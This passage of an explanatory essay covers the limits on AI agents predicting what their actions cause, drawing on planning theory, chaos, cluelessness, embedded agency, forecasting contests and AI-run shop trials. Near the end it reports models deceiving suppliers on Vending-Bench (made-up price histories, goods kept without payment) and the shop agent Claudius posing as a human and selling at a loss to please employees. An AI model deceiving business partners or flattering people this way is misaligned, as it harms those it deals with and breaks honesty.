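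An agent can also miss the conditions that an action depends on. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, describe the qualification problem, which is that most actions have more preconditions than anyone can list. Driving to the supermarket to buy milk works only if the car starts, the road and shop are open, the shop has milk and the bank card works. Each condition is very likely to hold, but leaving many of them out of the model can make a plan seem more reliable than it is. A plan that depends on 200 independent conditions, each 99.9% likely to hold, works only about 82% of the time.

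One common shortcut is to treat anything not on record as false. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) calls this the closed-world assumption. If an airline's database has no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, a program may conclude that there is no such flight. This can make the database much smaller. In one of Reiter's examples, a database of four teachers and three students needs only four entries for who teaches whom and can leave out the eight for who does not.

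The closed-world assumption treats any statement a program can't prove as false. Reiter pointed out that this requires complete knowledge of the subject. An airline knows all its own flights, and a chess program knows where every piece is. But a shopping robot may not know about all roadworks, so a lack of recorded roadworks is only weak evidence that there are none. The assumption can also produce contradictions. If a program knows that either the battery or the starter has failed but can't prove which, it will conclude that neither has, which contradicts what it already knows.

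The shortcut is dangerous for a consequentialist agent because it treats what is unknown as having a probability of zero. An outcome with *P(o | a)* = 0 adds nothing to the expected-utility sum, however terrible it would be.

### What learned models change

A neural network does not need hand-written frame axioms, because it can learn from examples what an action leaves unchanged. If the training data contain many cups that keep their colour when people move them, the network will predict the same for the next cup. Large language models have also learned a great deal about what can go wrong on a trip to the supermarket, but a model does not always use the relevant knowledge it has.

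In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, report that the four chatbots in the first post all advised walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) connects this error to the frame problem, because the question doesn't mention where the car is and the model has to infer that the car's location matters. In the paper's tests of a single model, a prompt that imposed structured reasoning raised the share of correct answers from 0% to 85%.

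A model may recommend driving merely out of caution, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it took the unstated condition into account. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 everyday questions in two versions. In the first version, an unstated condition rules out the easy option. The second removes that condition with a small edit, such as replacing a couch that somebody has to move with a lamp. A model that takes the condition into account should choose the more demanding option only in the first version. The table gives the results for some of the ten models and for the people who checked the questions (the differences were calculated from unrounded figures).

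| | Demanding option, condition present | Demanding option, condition absent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, but it also applied conditions that were not there. The human figures slightly overstate human performance, because the same ratings were used to choose which questions stayed in the test.

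Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. Distance should make no difference, since the car has to be there anyway. But the preference for walking fell with distance along nearly the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, only shifted towards driving, so the need to bring the car counted as just one consideration among several. Six of the seven models recommended walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

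Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 tasks that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and included many numbers to distract from the problem. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, objected to 54.8% of the tasks. The researchers selected tasks that made a model fail, so this isn't the rate to expect in everyday use. Some models identified the problem and went ahead anyway. When GLM-5.1 identified the problem, it still went ahead 86% of the time. When the researchers asked about the relevant fact separately, the models often answered correctly. R1 failed in the same way, with the fact about the bomb already in its memory.

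Language models can predict the results of actions better when they keep explicit track of the situation. Wu and Liu had models write out the state of every object after each action. On questions about the final state in a puzzle with trucks and crates, this raised GPT-4o's score from 74% to 95%. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 82% to 66%, probably because the smaller model made more mistakes when updating the states. Both models are now old. But even though these puzzles state all the objects and rules, the models' errors resembled the classic problems of working out what an action leaves unchanged, what side effects it has and what preconditions it needs.

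Learning removes most of the work of writing rules, and better models will probably use their general knowledge more reliably. But the agent still has to look or ask to find out local facts, such as whether a particular car has fuel, and it will do so only if it suspects that the fact matters.

### Errors that add up

Even a model that includes every relevant fact will usually be slightly wrong about what happens next. This may not matter for one step, but planning many steps ahead means repeatedly applying the model to its own predictions, so the errors can accumulate. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement-learning theory, gives an upper limit on the resulting error in a plan's predicted value.

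We need a way to value an endless run of rewards. The usual method, given by Card and Smith (2020) in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, is to multiply a reward *t* steps away by $\gamma^t$ and add the results, where the discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1. When *γ* is 0, only immediate rewards count, and when it is 1, rewards at all times count equally. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, and *γ* is below 1, the total can't exceed $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when *γ* is 0.99.

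Now fix a policy. Let *V(s)* be its true value from state *s*, and $\hat V(s)$ the value that the world model gives. Assume that the model has the rewards right. Its probabilities for the next state are a little off: for any set of possible next states, the model's probability differs from the true one by at most *ε*. Write *E* for an average over next states *s′* with the true probabilities, and *Ê* for the average with the model's. The immediate reward is the same in both, so the gap comes entirely from what follows:

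$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma\left[E\,V(s') - \hat E\,\hat V(s')\right]$$

Adding and subtracting $\hat E\,V(s')$ inside the bracket gives

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma\left[E\,V(s') - \hat E\,V(s')\right] + \gamma\,\hat E\left[V(s') - \hat V(s')\right]$$

The difference $E\,V(s') - \hat E\,V(s')$ is the effect of averaging the same values with slightly wrong probabilities. At most *ε* of the probability is in the wrong place, and no two values are further apart than 1/(1 − *γ*), so this difference is at most *ε*/(1 − *γ*). The remaining term is an average of the gap at the next step, so it can't exceed *γ* times the largest gap anywhere. Call that largest gap *D*. Then

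$$D \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

If a model has *ε* = 0.01, which is very good for most purposes, and the discount factor is 0.99, the limit is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. Values range only from 0 to 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

The lemma is too pessimistic here because it adds *ε* to the error in the probabilities at every step without end, although no probability can be wrong by more than 1. A more careful calculation lowers the limit on the error in the value to about 50. An error that large can occur. For example, if a machine runs forever and earns 1 per step, its value is 100, but a model that wrongly gives it a 1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step will put the value at about 50.

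Most errors do far less damage than this error, which is always in the same direction and has serious, permanent effects. A delivery robot that is wrong about which corridor is free loses a few seconds and then is back on its planned route. Errors also matter less when the agent only compares plans. If its model undervalues all of them equally, the best plan still ranks first.

Planning also introduces a bias. The agent picks the plan with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick plans that its model overrates. Suppose 100 plans are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model will overrate the plan that looks best by about 2.5 on average. Searching through more plans can therefore make the agent's predictions about its chosen plan worse, even though the model hasn't changed.

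One remedy is to simulate only a few steps ahead. Without discounting, the error in the total reward over *H* steps is at most about $\varepsilon H^2/2$. If *ε* = 0.01, that is about 0.5 out of a possible 10 over ten steps, but about 50 out of a possible 100 over a hundred steps. The agent can start each short simulation from a situation that has really occurred, and use a learned estimate for the value of everything afterwards. AlphaZero and MuZero do something similar when they use their networks to estimate the value of positions in unfinished games. If an action's benefit comes only after twenty steps, a ten-step simulation won't show it, so the agent has to rely on the estimate, which may be wrong.

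The agent can also replan. It carries out the first step of its plan, observes what happened, and makes a new plan from there, as Winfield's laboratory robot did every half second. A ship whose compass is off by one degree ends up about 1.7 km from where it should be after 100 km. If the crew checks its position and corrects the course every 10 km, the ship never strays by more than about 175 meters. But replanning works only when the agent can see an error while it can still be corrected, so it doesn't help with effects that appear years later or mistakes that nobody can undo.

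### Differences that grow

A program can record the position of a chess piece exactly, but it can record temperature and wind only approximately. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from a printout that gave the numbers to three decimal places instead of six. The new run soon diverged from the old one, and before long the two had nothing in common. Both runs used the same program, so the world model was perfect in this comparison, and the runs diverged only because the starting values were slightly wrong.

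Systems that behave like this are called chaotic. A small initial error $\delta_0$ grows roughly as

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

where *λ* measures how fast neighbouring histories separate. The forecast remains useful until the error reaches some tolerable size *Δ*, which takes a time of

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Large improvements in measurement accuracy extend a forecast only a little, because the forecast's length grows with the logarithm of the accuracy. If errors double every two days, instruments that are a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by about 20 days.

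Lorenz later argued that the atmosphere is even harder to predict than this, because small eddies change faster than large weather systems. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added eight days, the next four, then two, and so on, the total would never reach 16 days. These numbers are illustrative, but Lorenz put the real limit for detailed weather forecasts at roughly two weeks.

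Chaos limits detailed forecasts, but an agent may not need them. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, and a hotel can plan on that. An agent that can correct its actions frequently also has less need for detailed forecasts. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict which way it will be leaning in a minute, but only has to react to how it is leaning now. Chaos is a much bigger problem for an agent that has to commit to a plan in advance.

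*The Cluelessness Objection* (Chappell, 2023) reconstructs James Lenman's argument from 2000 that we have no idea what the overall results of our actions will be. Driving somewhere today delays other people by a few seconds. Sooner or later this changes when some couple conceives, so a different sperm reaches the egg and they have a different child. That child affects other people in turn, and after some centuries the differences may include who becomes a dictator. Lenman concluded that a theory that judges actions by their overall results can't guide us.

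A natural response to this uncertainty is to choose actions by their expected value, since their unknown effects may cancel out. Suppose an action saves one life now and, in the distant future, will either cause or prevent a million deaths, each with a probability of 50%. The distant effects add 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 0 lives in expectation, so the action is still worth one life. Hilary Greaves defended this reasoning in 2016 for what she calls simple cluelessness, where we have no more reason to expect good unknown effects than bad ones. For example, it would be strange to think that saving a random stranger is more likely to cause a genocide in the far future than to prevent one.

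But the cancellation has to be almost exact. If the probability of causing the deaths is 50.0001% and the probability of preventing them is 49.9999%, the expected distant effects come to −2 lives, and the action looks harmful overall. Greaves also describes cases of complex cluelessness, where there are systematic reasons on both sides and we can't tell how to weigh them. For example, preventing child deaths from malaria may lead to a lasting increase in population, which could be good or bad for later generations, and nobody has grounds for assuming that the reasons on each side balance.

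Chappell answers that considerations we can't assess give us no reason to act either way, so the life saved counts for one until somebody shows otherwise. This is a sensible rule for a person who has to act. But it effectively sets the disputed term to zero, and the calculation above shows how much the result depends on that choice. We could instead use a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Chappell worries that we might then have no more reason to support the Against Malaria Foundation than a "For Malaria Foundation".

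Chappell also argues that cluelessness wouldn't refute consequentialism as a moral theory. The fate of the world still matters even if it depends on whether someone pulls a lever left or right and nobody knows which way will save it. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help an engineer build an agent that has to choose which way to pull the lever.

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is a fact about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Suppose a man helps an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. If the world contains real chance, there is no fact about what would have happened at the pub and afterwards, just as it isn't true of any ticket that it would have won the next lottery, because each one might have lost. If the world is deterministic, the rest of history depends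 on exactly how he would have gone. "Going to the pub" doesn't specify whether he arrives 17 or 18 milliseconds after a given second, and that difference could change which people are later born.

This objection applies to theories that compare what each action would actually lead to. One of the replies Hájek considers is to use probabilities instead, as an agent that follows the expected-utility formula already does. His objection still applies to a planner that simulates a single future for each action, as Winfield's robot did. One simulated future is a fair sample of what could happen over ten seconds in a small arena, but over ten years it is just one of an enormous number of possible futures.

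AI designers mostly avoid these questions by ending the calculation early, with a short horizon or a discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, an effect 1,000 years away has less than a twenty-thousandth of the weight of the same effect today. The agent can then make a choice because its designers decided to care less about the distant future, even though they know no more about it than before.

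### An agent inside its own world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game. He acts only through the controller, observes only the screen, and can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same kind of matter as everything else and is much smaller than the world she has to model.

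For Alexei there is an exact theory, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which describes an ideal agent in an unknown environment. AIXI considers every computer program *q* that could have produced its observations so far. In a slightly rearranged form, it picks the policy *π* with the highest

$$\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\, R(q,\pi)$$

*R(q, π)* is the reward that *π* would collect from now on if *q* were the true environment, and *ℓ(q)* is the length of the program in bits. Shorter programs get more weight, with a 10-bit program counting 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI drops programs as new observations contradict them.

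No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to go through infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which of them will finish. Demski and Garrabrant care more that AIXI is far bigger than any environment it considers and stands outside all of them, so none of the programs has to contain AIXI itself.

AIXI's good behaviour depends on an assumption called realizability: the agent gives the true environment at least some probability from the start. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's probability by how well it predicted the data, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. Realizability generally fails for Emmy because a complete model of the world would have to include Emmy, and therefore her model, in every detail. Her model of herself would have to be as large as she is, which leaves no room to model the rest of the world.

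Demski and Garrabrant allow that the laws and starting conditions of the world might be short enough for a small agent to store. Even then, the agent could work out their consequences only very roughly. A chess player who knows all the rules but can't see who is winning has the same problem on a smaller scale.

An agent that doesn't consider the true hypothesis can become almost certain of a false one. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, when in fact the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each tail halves them. If the agent starts with even odds, then after 55 heads and 45 tails the odds are $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. A fair coin gives a result at least this uneven, in either direction, in more than a third of all series of 100 tosses. If the agent keeps tossing, it will keep switching between near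 certainty of one false hypothesis and near certainty of the other.

An agent has a partial guarantee that its predictions will be nearly as good as those of its best hypothesis, even if all its hypotheses are false. If we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the agent's total score never falls behind that of any of its hypotheses by more than a fixed amount. For a hypothesis that started with a probability of 1/1,024, the total shortfall is at most 10 bits, however long the agent goes on.

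This guarantee doesn't extend to actions. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the known results on how well AIXI acts all assume realizability. Without it, an agent may predict well and still be wrong about what causes what. A consequentialist agent needs this causal knowledge to work out what would follow from an action it hasn't taken yet.

Emmy's own choices cause a further difficulty, since they are events in the world that she is modelling. Suppose she can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and she already knows that she will take the $10. To evaluate the $5, she needs the probability of each outcome *o* given the action *a* of taking it:

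$$P(o \mid a) = \frac{P(o \text{ and } a)}{P(a)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

The more an agent knows about its own behavior, the less it can work out about what would happen if it acted differently. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple program that chooses between $5 and $10 and ends up taking the $5. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10, and it takes the $10 if it finds none. In logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the program takes the $5, the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true. Löb's theorem implies that, with enough time, the program finds a proof of this kind and takes the $5, which makes the proof's conclusion true.

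Practical planners avoid this problem by treating their own action as an input they can set freely, as though they were outside the world like Alexei. This usually does no harm, but Winfield's robot dithered partly because it mispredicted its own moves.

Other people can also react to a prediction and make it false. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of an unfinished road, whose construction team looks at the map and then builds the road somewhere else, so no map can be right. That team is deliberately contrary, but people with ordinary motives can have a similar effect. Card and Smith point out that banks will respond to any new lending law by pursuing their own interests within the letter of the law. A legislator who predicts the law's results from how banks behaved before it will therefore often be wrong.

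A forecast can sometimes account for how people will react to it. Suppose 90% of drivers would take the main road if nobody forecast any traffic there, and each percentage point in the forecast leads 0.8% of all drivers to avoid it. A forecast of 90% then leaves only 18% on the main road. But a forecast of 50% leaves 90 − 0.8 × 50 = 50%, so it comes true. Game theory uses the same idea. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose choice is predictable loses to an opponent who predicts it, but if both players choose at random, with an equal chance of each option, neither gains anything from knowing the other's method.

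To find such a balance, the forecaster has to know how people will react, and those people may be forecasting too. If two programs each try to predict the other by running a copy of it, each copy starts another copy, and neither program ever finishes. Demski and Garrabrant describe a mathematical device called a reflective oracle, which avoids this loop by answering at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents that use the oracle can model one another consistently, but it requires unlimited computing power.

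The more influence an agent has, the more its predictions need to account for its own effects. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, and a household robot can safely ignore its effect on the price of milk. But a trading program can't ignore its effect if it moves the market it predicts, and neither can an adviser whom millions of people follow.

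## How well can current AI systems predict what their actions will cause?

AI systems now forecast many events about as well as the best human forecasters. But a consequentialist agent has to predict what would happen if it took a certain action, and an excellent forecaster can still get this badly wrong.

A hypothetical seaside shop sells sun cream and cold drinks. Half of all days are hot. Sun cream and drinks each have an 80% chance of selling well on a hot day and a 20% chance on a cool day. Apart from the weather, nothing links their sales. A program given only the sales records will detect that the two tend to sell well together. When sun cream sells well, there is an 80% chance that the day is hot, so the best possible forecast from those records is that drinks have a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% chance of selling well. When sun cream sells badly, the best forecast is 32%.

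Now the owner lets the program run the shop and asks it to sell more drinks. If it treats its forecasts as predictions of what its actions will cause, it will cut the price of sun cream, which it predicts will raise the chance of good drink sales from 32% to 68%. The sun cream sells out, but the discount doesn't change the weather. Drinks still sell well on 80% of hot days and 20% of cool ones, or 50% of all days, the same as without the discount.

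In the expected-utility formula, *P(o | a)* therefore has to mean the probability of *o* if the agent does *a*. Researchers often write this as *P(o | do(a))*, to distinguish it from how often *o* occurs when *a* happens to occur. In the shop,

$$P(\text{drinks} \mid \text{sun cream}) = 0.68, \qquad P(\text{drinks} \mid do(\text{sun cream})) = 0.50$$

More sales records of the same kind would not solve this problem. The program would also have to record the weather, or discount sun cream on days chosen by coin toss, so that the discount days are no hotter on average than the others.

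Sometimes a forecast is all an agent needs. The walker with the umbrella can't change the weather, so the chance of rain is the only probability the decision requires. Forecasting skill is useful to an agent to the extent that its decisions, like the walker's, depend on events it can't influence.

### Forecasting contests and hurricanes

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares AI bots with a team of experienced professional forecasters. Typical questions are how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether a company will file to go public by a certain date. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professionals in each season. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

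| Season | Bot team's score per question | Professionals significantly better? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 (May to August) | −0.26 | No |

The last gap is so small that equally good teams would differ by at least that much by chance more than nine times in ten. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The result also depends heavily on which bots are chosen. The summer team consisted of the ten best, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

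Another contest points the same way. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the top systems may be collecting prices from prediction markets instead of making their own forecasts. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it provides forecasts by people, but the institute itself found that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown.

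This objection matters more for planning than for forecasting. Copying a market price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but it doesn't help an agent considering an action nobody else has thought about, because there is no market on what would happen if, for example, one particular shop moved its candles to the window.

Contests also have trouble testing predictions about actions. For example, organisers can score the question "If the central bank cuts interest rates, will unemployment rise?" only if the bank does cut rates, and central banks tend to cut when they expect the economy to weaken. A forecaster who says "yes" may well be right, although the cut probably kept unemployment lower than it would otherwise have been. The sun-cream program made the same kind of mistake, and a contest would have given it a perfect score.

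Hurricane forecasting tests how well AI can predict an open physical system. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026) cites a paper published in August, which found that Google DeepMind's weather model predicts storms three days ahead as well, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead. The model can also generate 1,000 possible scenarios for a storm, which an agent could use to estimate how likely each outcome is.

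When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore near Destin. One storm proves little, but the averages, which are better evidence, also favour DeepMind's model. An extra day is a large gain in a system as chaotic as the weather.

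Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center still use their own judgment. Dan Brown, its operations chief, told eNCA that individual models can "wildly flip" a storm's predicted track or strength from one forecast to the next, so specialists decide which models fit a given storm and how to blend them. Brown also noted that physics-based models produced the baseline that the AI models trained on.

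None of this required the model to predict the effect of an action, since a forecast doesn't affect the storm. Suppose a mayor has to decide whether to evacuate a town. The model can estimate the chance that the storm hits, which is the same whatever the mayor does, but not how many people would leave if told to or how badly the roads would jam. To predict those, the mayor needs a model of how residents will respond to the order.

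### What an agent must know to pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned the probabilities of its actions' results, whether or not anyone built a world model into it. This limits how far an agent can get with the approach of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. The Pong players described earlier played this way, which worked until something changed.

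The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and then acts. A goal can be a single state to reach, or a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. Richens and colleagues use the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* of a goal is the largest number of sub-goals in any of its sequences. The agent does not need to be perfect. For every goal of depth up to *n*, it only has to satisfy

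$$P(\text{success with the agent's policy}) \ge (1-\delta)\, P(\text{success with the best policy})$$

where *δ* is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With *δ* = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent would.

The environment must have finitely many states and at least two available actions, and the agent must be able to see the current state. The probabilities of the next state must depend only on the current state and action, and must never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other by some series of actions.

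Let *p* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Under these conditions, anyone who knows the agent's policy can calculate an estimate $\hat p$ from it, with an error of at most

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The calculation uses only the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. Suppose a stiff door has a spring that shuts it again, and a push opens it 70% of the time. We ask a robot to push the door 100 times and give it two options: have the door open more than 60 times, or at most 60 times. The robot's first action shows which option it has chosen, and a competent robot will choose "more than 60". If we replace 60 with 80, it will choose "at most 80". By trying different numbers, we find that it switches at around 70, so its policy contains the 70% even though we never ask it for a probability.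 A robot that switched at 40 would often choose the wrong option for numbers between 40 and 70, and would fail too often to satisfy the condition. An imperfect robot can make some wrong choices, but mostly where the two options are about equally likely.

The next table gives the largest possible error when *p* is 0.5.

| Depth of goals *n* | Failure rate *δ* = 0.1 | Failure rate *δ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
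| 10 | 0.25 | no useful limit |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Making goals ten times deeper cuts the limit on the error to roughly a third. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent at a depth of 1,000 must still know this probability to within 0.07. For agents that rarely fail, the limit shrinks faster with depth, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.

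Rare events are an exception. With *p* = 0.001, *n* = 100 and *δ* = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. Such an agent may treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible and still meet the condition, because the event hardly affects its success rate. If the event is a fire, the agent's designers would want a more accurate estimate.

An agent that plans only one step ahead has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If pushing the door is better than any alternative, the agent will push whether the door opens 70% of the time or 20%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is perfect at immediate goals put no bounds on these probabilities. An agent needs the actual figures when it has to weigh one chain of steps against another.

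The researchers also tried the method on an agent in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With more training experience, the agent could handle deeper goals, and the average error in the extracted model fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, so it did not meet the theorem's condition, but the extraction still worked because the agent did well on average. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to find out what an agent has learned, though an environment with 20 states is much simpler than a shop.

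Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle many kinds of task in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. They also infer that where nobody can learn such a model, no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks. The argument is sound, but it applies only to agents with guaranteed performance. An agent may be useful even if it fails at strange goals, such as making a door open at most 63 times in 100, and it may then not need precise probabilities, just as people run shops successfully with quite rough ideas of what their customers will do.

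The theorem's conditions also exclude much of what makes the open environments of the last section difficult. The theorem requires fixed probabilities, but customers' habits change. It requires the agent to see the whole state, which agents seldom do, although a follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of it. It also requires that every state be reachable from every other, which excludes permanent damage. Richens and colleagues expect harder environments to demand more of agents, which seems right, but the theorem doesn't show that any current system has met those demands.

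Even an agent that meets the condition perfectly can lack some causal knowledge. For example, if the program in the seaside shop can only decide how much stock to order, it can learn exactly what follows from each order without learning whether sun-cream sales drive drink sales, because none of its actions depend on the answer. The answer starts to matter if the owner later lets the program set prices. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

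### Simulators learned from data

Some researchers try to learn the world model directly. The term is now used fairly loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* applies it to models of how states change, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Some of these are more useful for planning than others. A video generator can produce a convincing clip of a robot hand lifting a cup, but planning requires predicting whether specific commands would make a particular hand lift a particular cup.

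The mistake about sun cream can happen here too. If people recorded mostly successful grasps, a model trained on the recordings may learn that cups go up when hands come near, and predict a successful grasp even when the commands would make the hand miss. Its videos would still match the recordings very well, so to find the error, a tester has to keep the starting scene the same, change only the commands, and compare the predictions with what the real robot does.

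Testers also have to check predictions over many steps, because errors accumulate. If a model simulating a computer predicts each new screen correctly 98% of the time when all the earlier ones were right, it has only about a 36% chance of getting 50 screens in a row right. The setting also matters. For example, MuZero's learned models supported long searches much better in Go than in Atari games.

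Language models can also serve as simulators. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a model trained to predict how digital environments respond to AI agents' actions. It starts from the premise that research on language-model agents has focused almost entirely on choosing actions and has neglected predicting their results. The simulator can be separate from the agent, or one model can do both jobs. A combined model could check its own plans before carrying them out, but any mistaken assumption it makes when planning will probably recur when it simulates the plan.

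### Running a shop

An agent that runs a business has many chances to be wrong about the effects of its actions. It buys stock, sets prices and hires people, and sees the results over the following weeks. The company Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run both simulated and real businesses. In its simulation, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine, and has one simulated year to make money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average final balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. All four models multiplied their starting money by at least 18 on average, so they must have predicted the simulated customers fairly well.

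All three newly tested models (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5) also deceived their suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. The deception was not a failure of prediction, and may even have required some skill at predicting. Only the final bank balance counts in the test.

AI systems have done less well in the real world. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money, that Claudius at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Claudius did quickly find suppliers for unusual requests. Anthropic attributed some of the failures to its setup of the trial and others to the model's limits.

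The next phase went better. Anthropic used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave Claudius software for keeping track of customers, and opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss became rare. The Decoder notes that people could still manipulate the agent, and that it still made legal errors and was often too friendly. Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and locations over the same period, without an experiment to separate their effects, we can't tell from the profits alone which change was responsible.

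In April 2026 Andon Labs gave Luna, another agent that runs on Claude models, a much harder task. Luna was told to open a shop on a San Francisco street and given a corporate credit card and internet access. It hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay, according to Fortune (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) collects press reports from five months later. Luna had $60,000 left of its initial $100,000. The shop sold board games, random paperbacks, soap dispensers and a few snacks. A reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon found no other customers, although the location was good for attracting passers-by.

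Bad prediction explains only some of what went wrong in these trials.

| What happened | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Luna stocked goods that few people bought | It mispredicted demand |
| Luna told a clerk to check something in the back, which would have left the shop floor unattended | It missed a side effect |
| Luna forgot a staff policy that it had written itself | Memory |
| Luna kept asking the clerk to remove a "coaster" that was a built-in electrical cover | Perception |
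| Luna heard "Olipop", a soda, as "lollipop" | Perception |
| Claudius sold tungsten cubes at a loss when employees urged it to | Mostly eagerness to please |

Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten its own policy and had to be reminded of it before the dismissal of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Pandey (2026) adds in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that people reviewed the decision and carried it out, and that the case showed how agents struggle to act without a direct prompt. Even an agent that could predict perfectly what another month of lateness would do to the shop would do nothing if nothing prompted it to consider the question. Human managers also hire people who turn out to be unreliable, so the hiring itself is only weak evidence of bad prediction.

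The stock is the clearest case of bad prediction, and a difference between the two real shops may help explain it. Anthropic's employees often told Claudius what they wanted, so for those orders it had to find a supplier and set a price, but not guess whether anyone would be interested. Luna had to guess what strangers would buy from a shop they had never visited. The simulated vending machine is easier in another way, because its customers behave as its programmers decided.

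Luna's losses are only weak evidence about how well AI predicts in general. New shops run by people often lose money too, and Andon Labs had no human-managed shop with the same budget for comparison. Luna also wasn't fully in charge. The clerk told a journalist that it was almost as though he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. Customers may also have stayed away for reasons other than the stock, such as having to order a soda from Luna through a telephone receiver.

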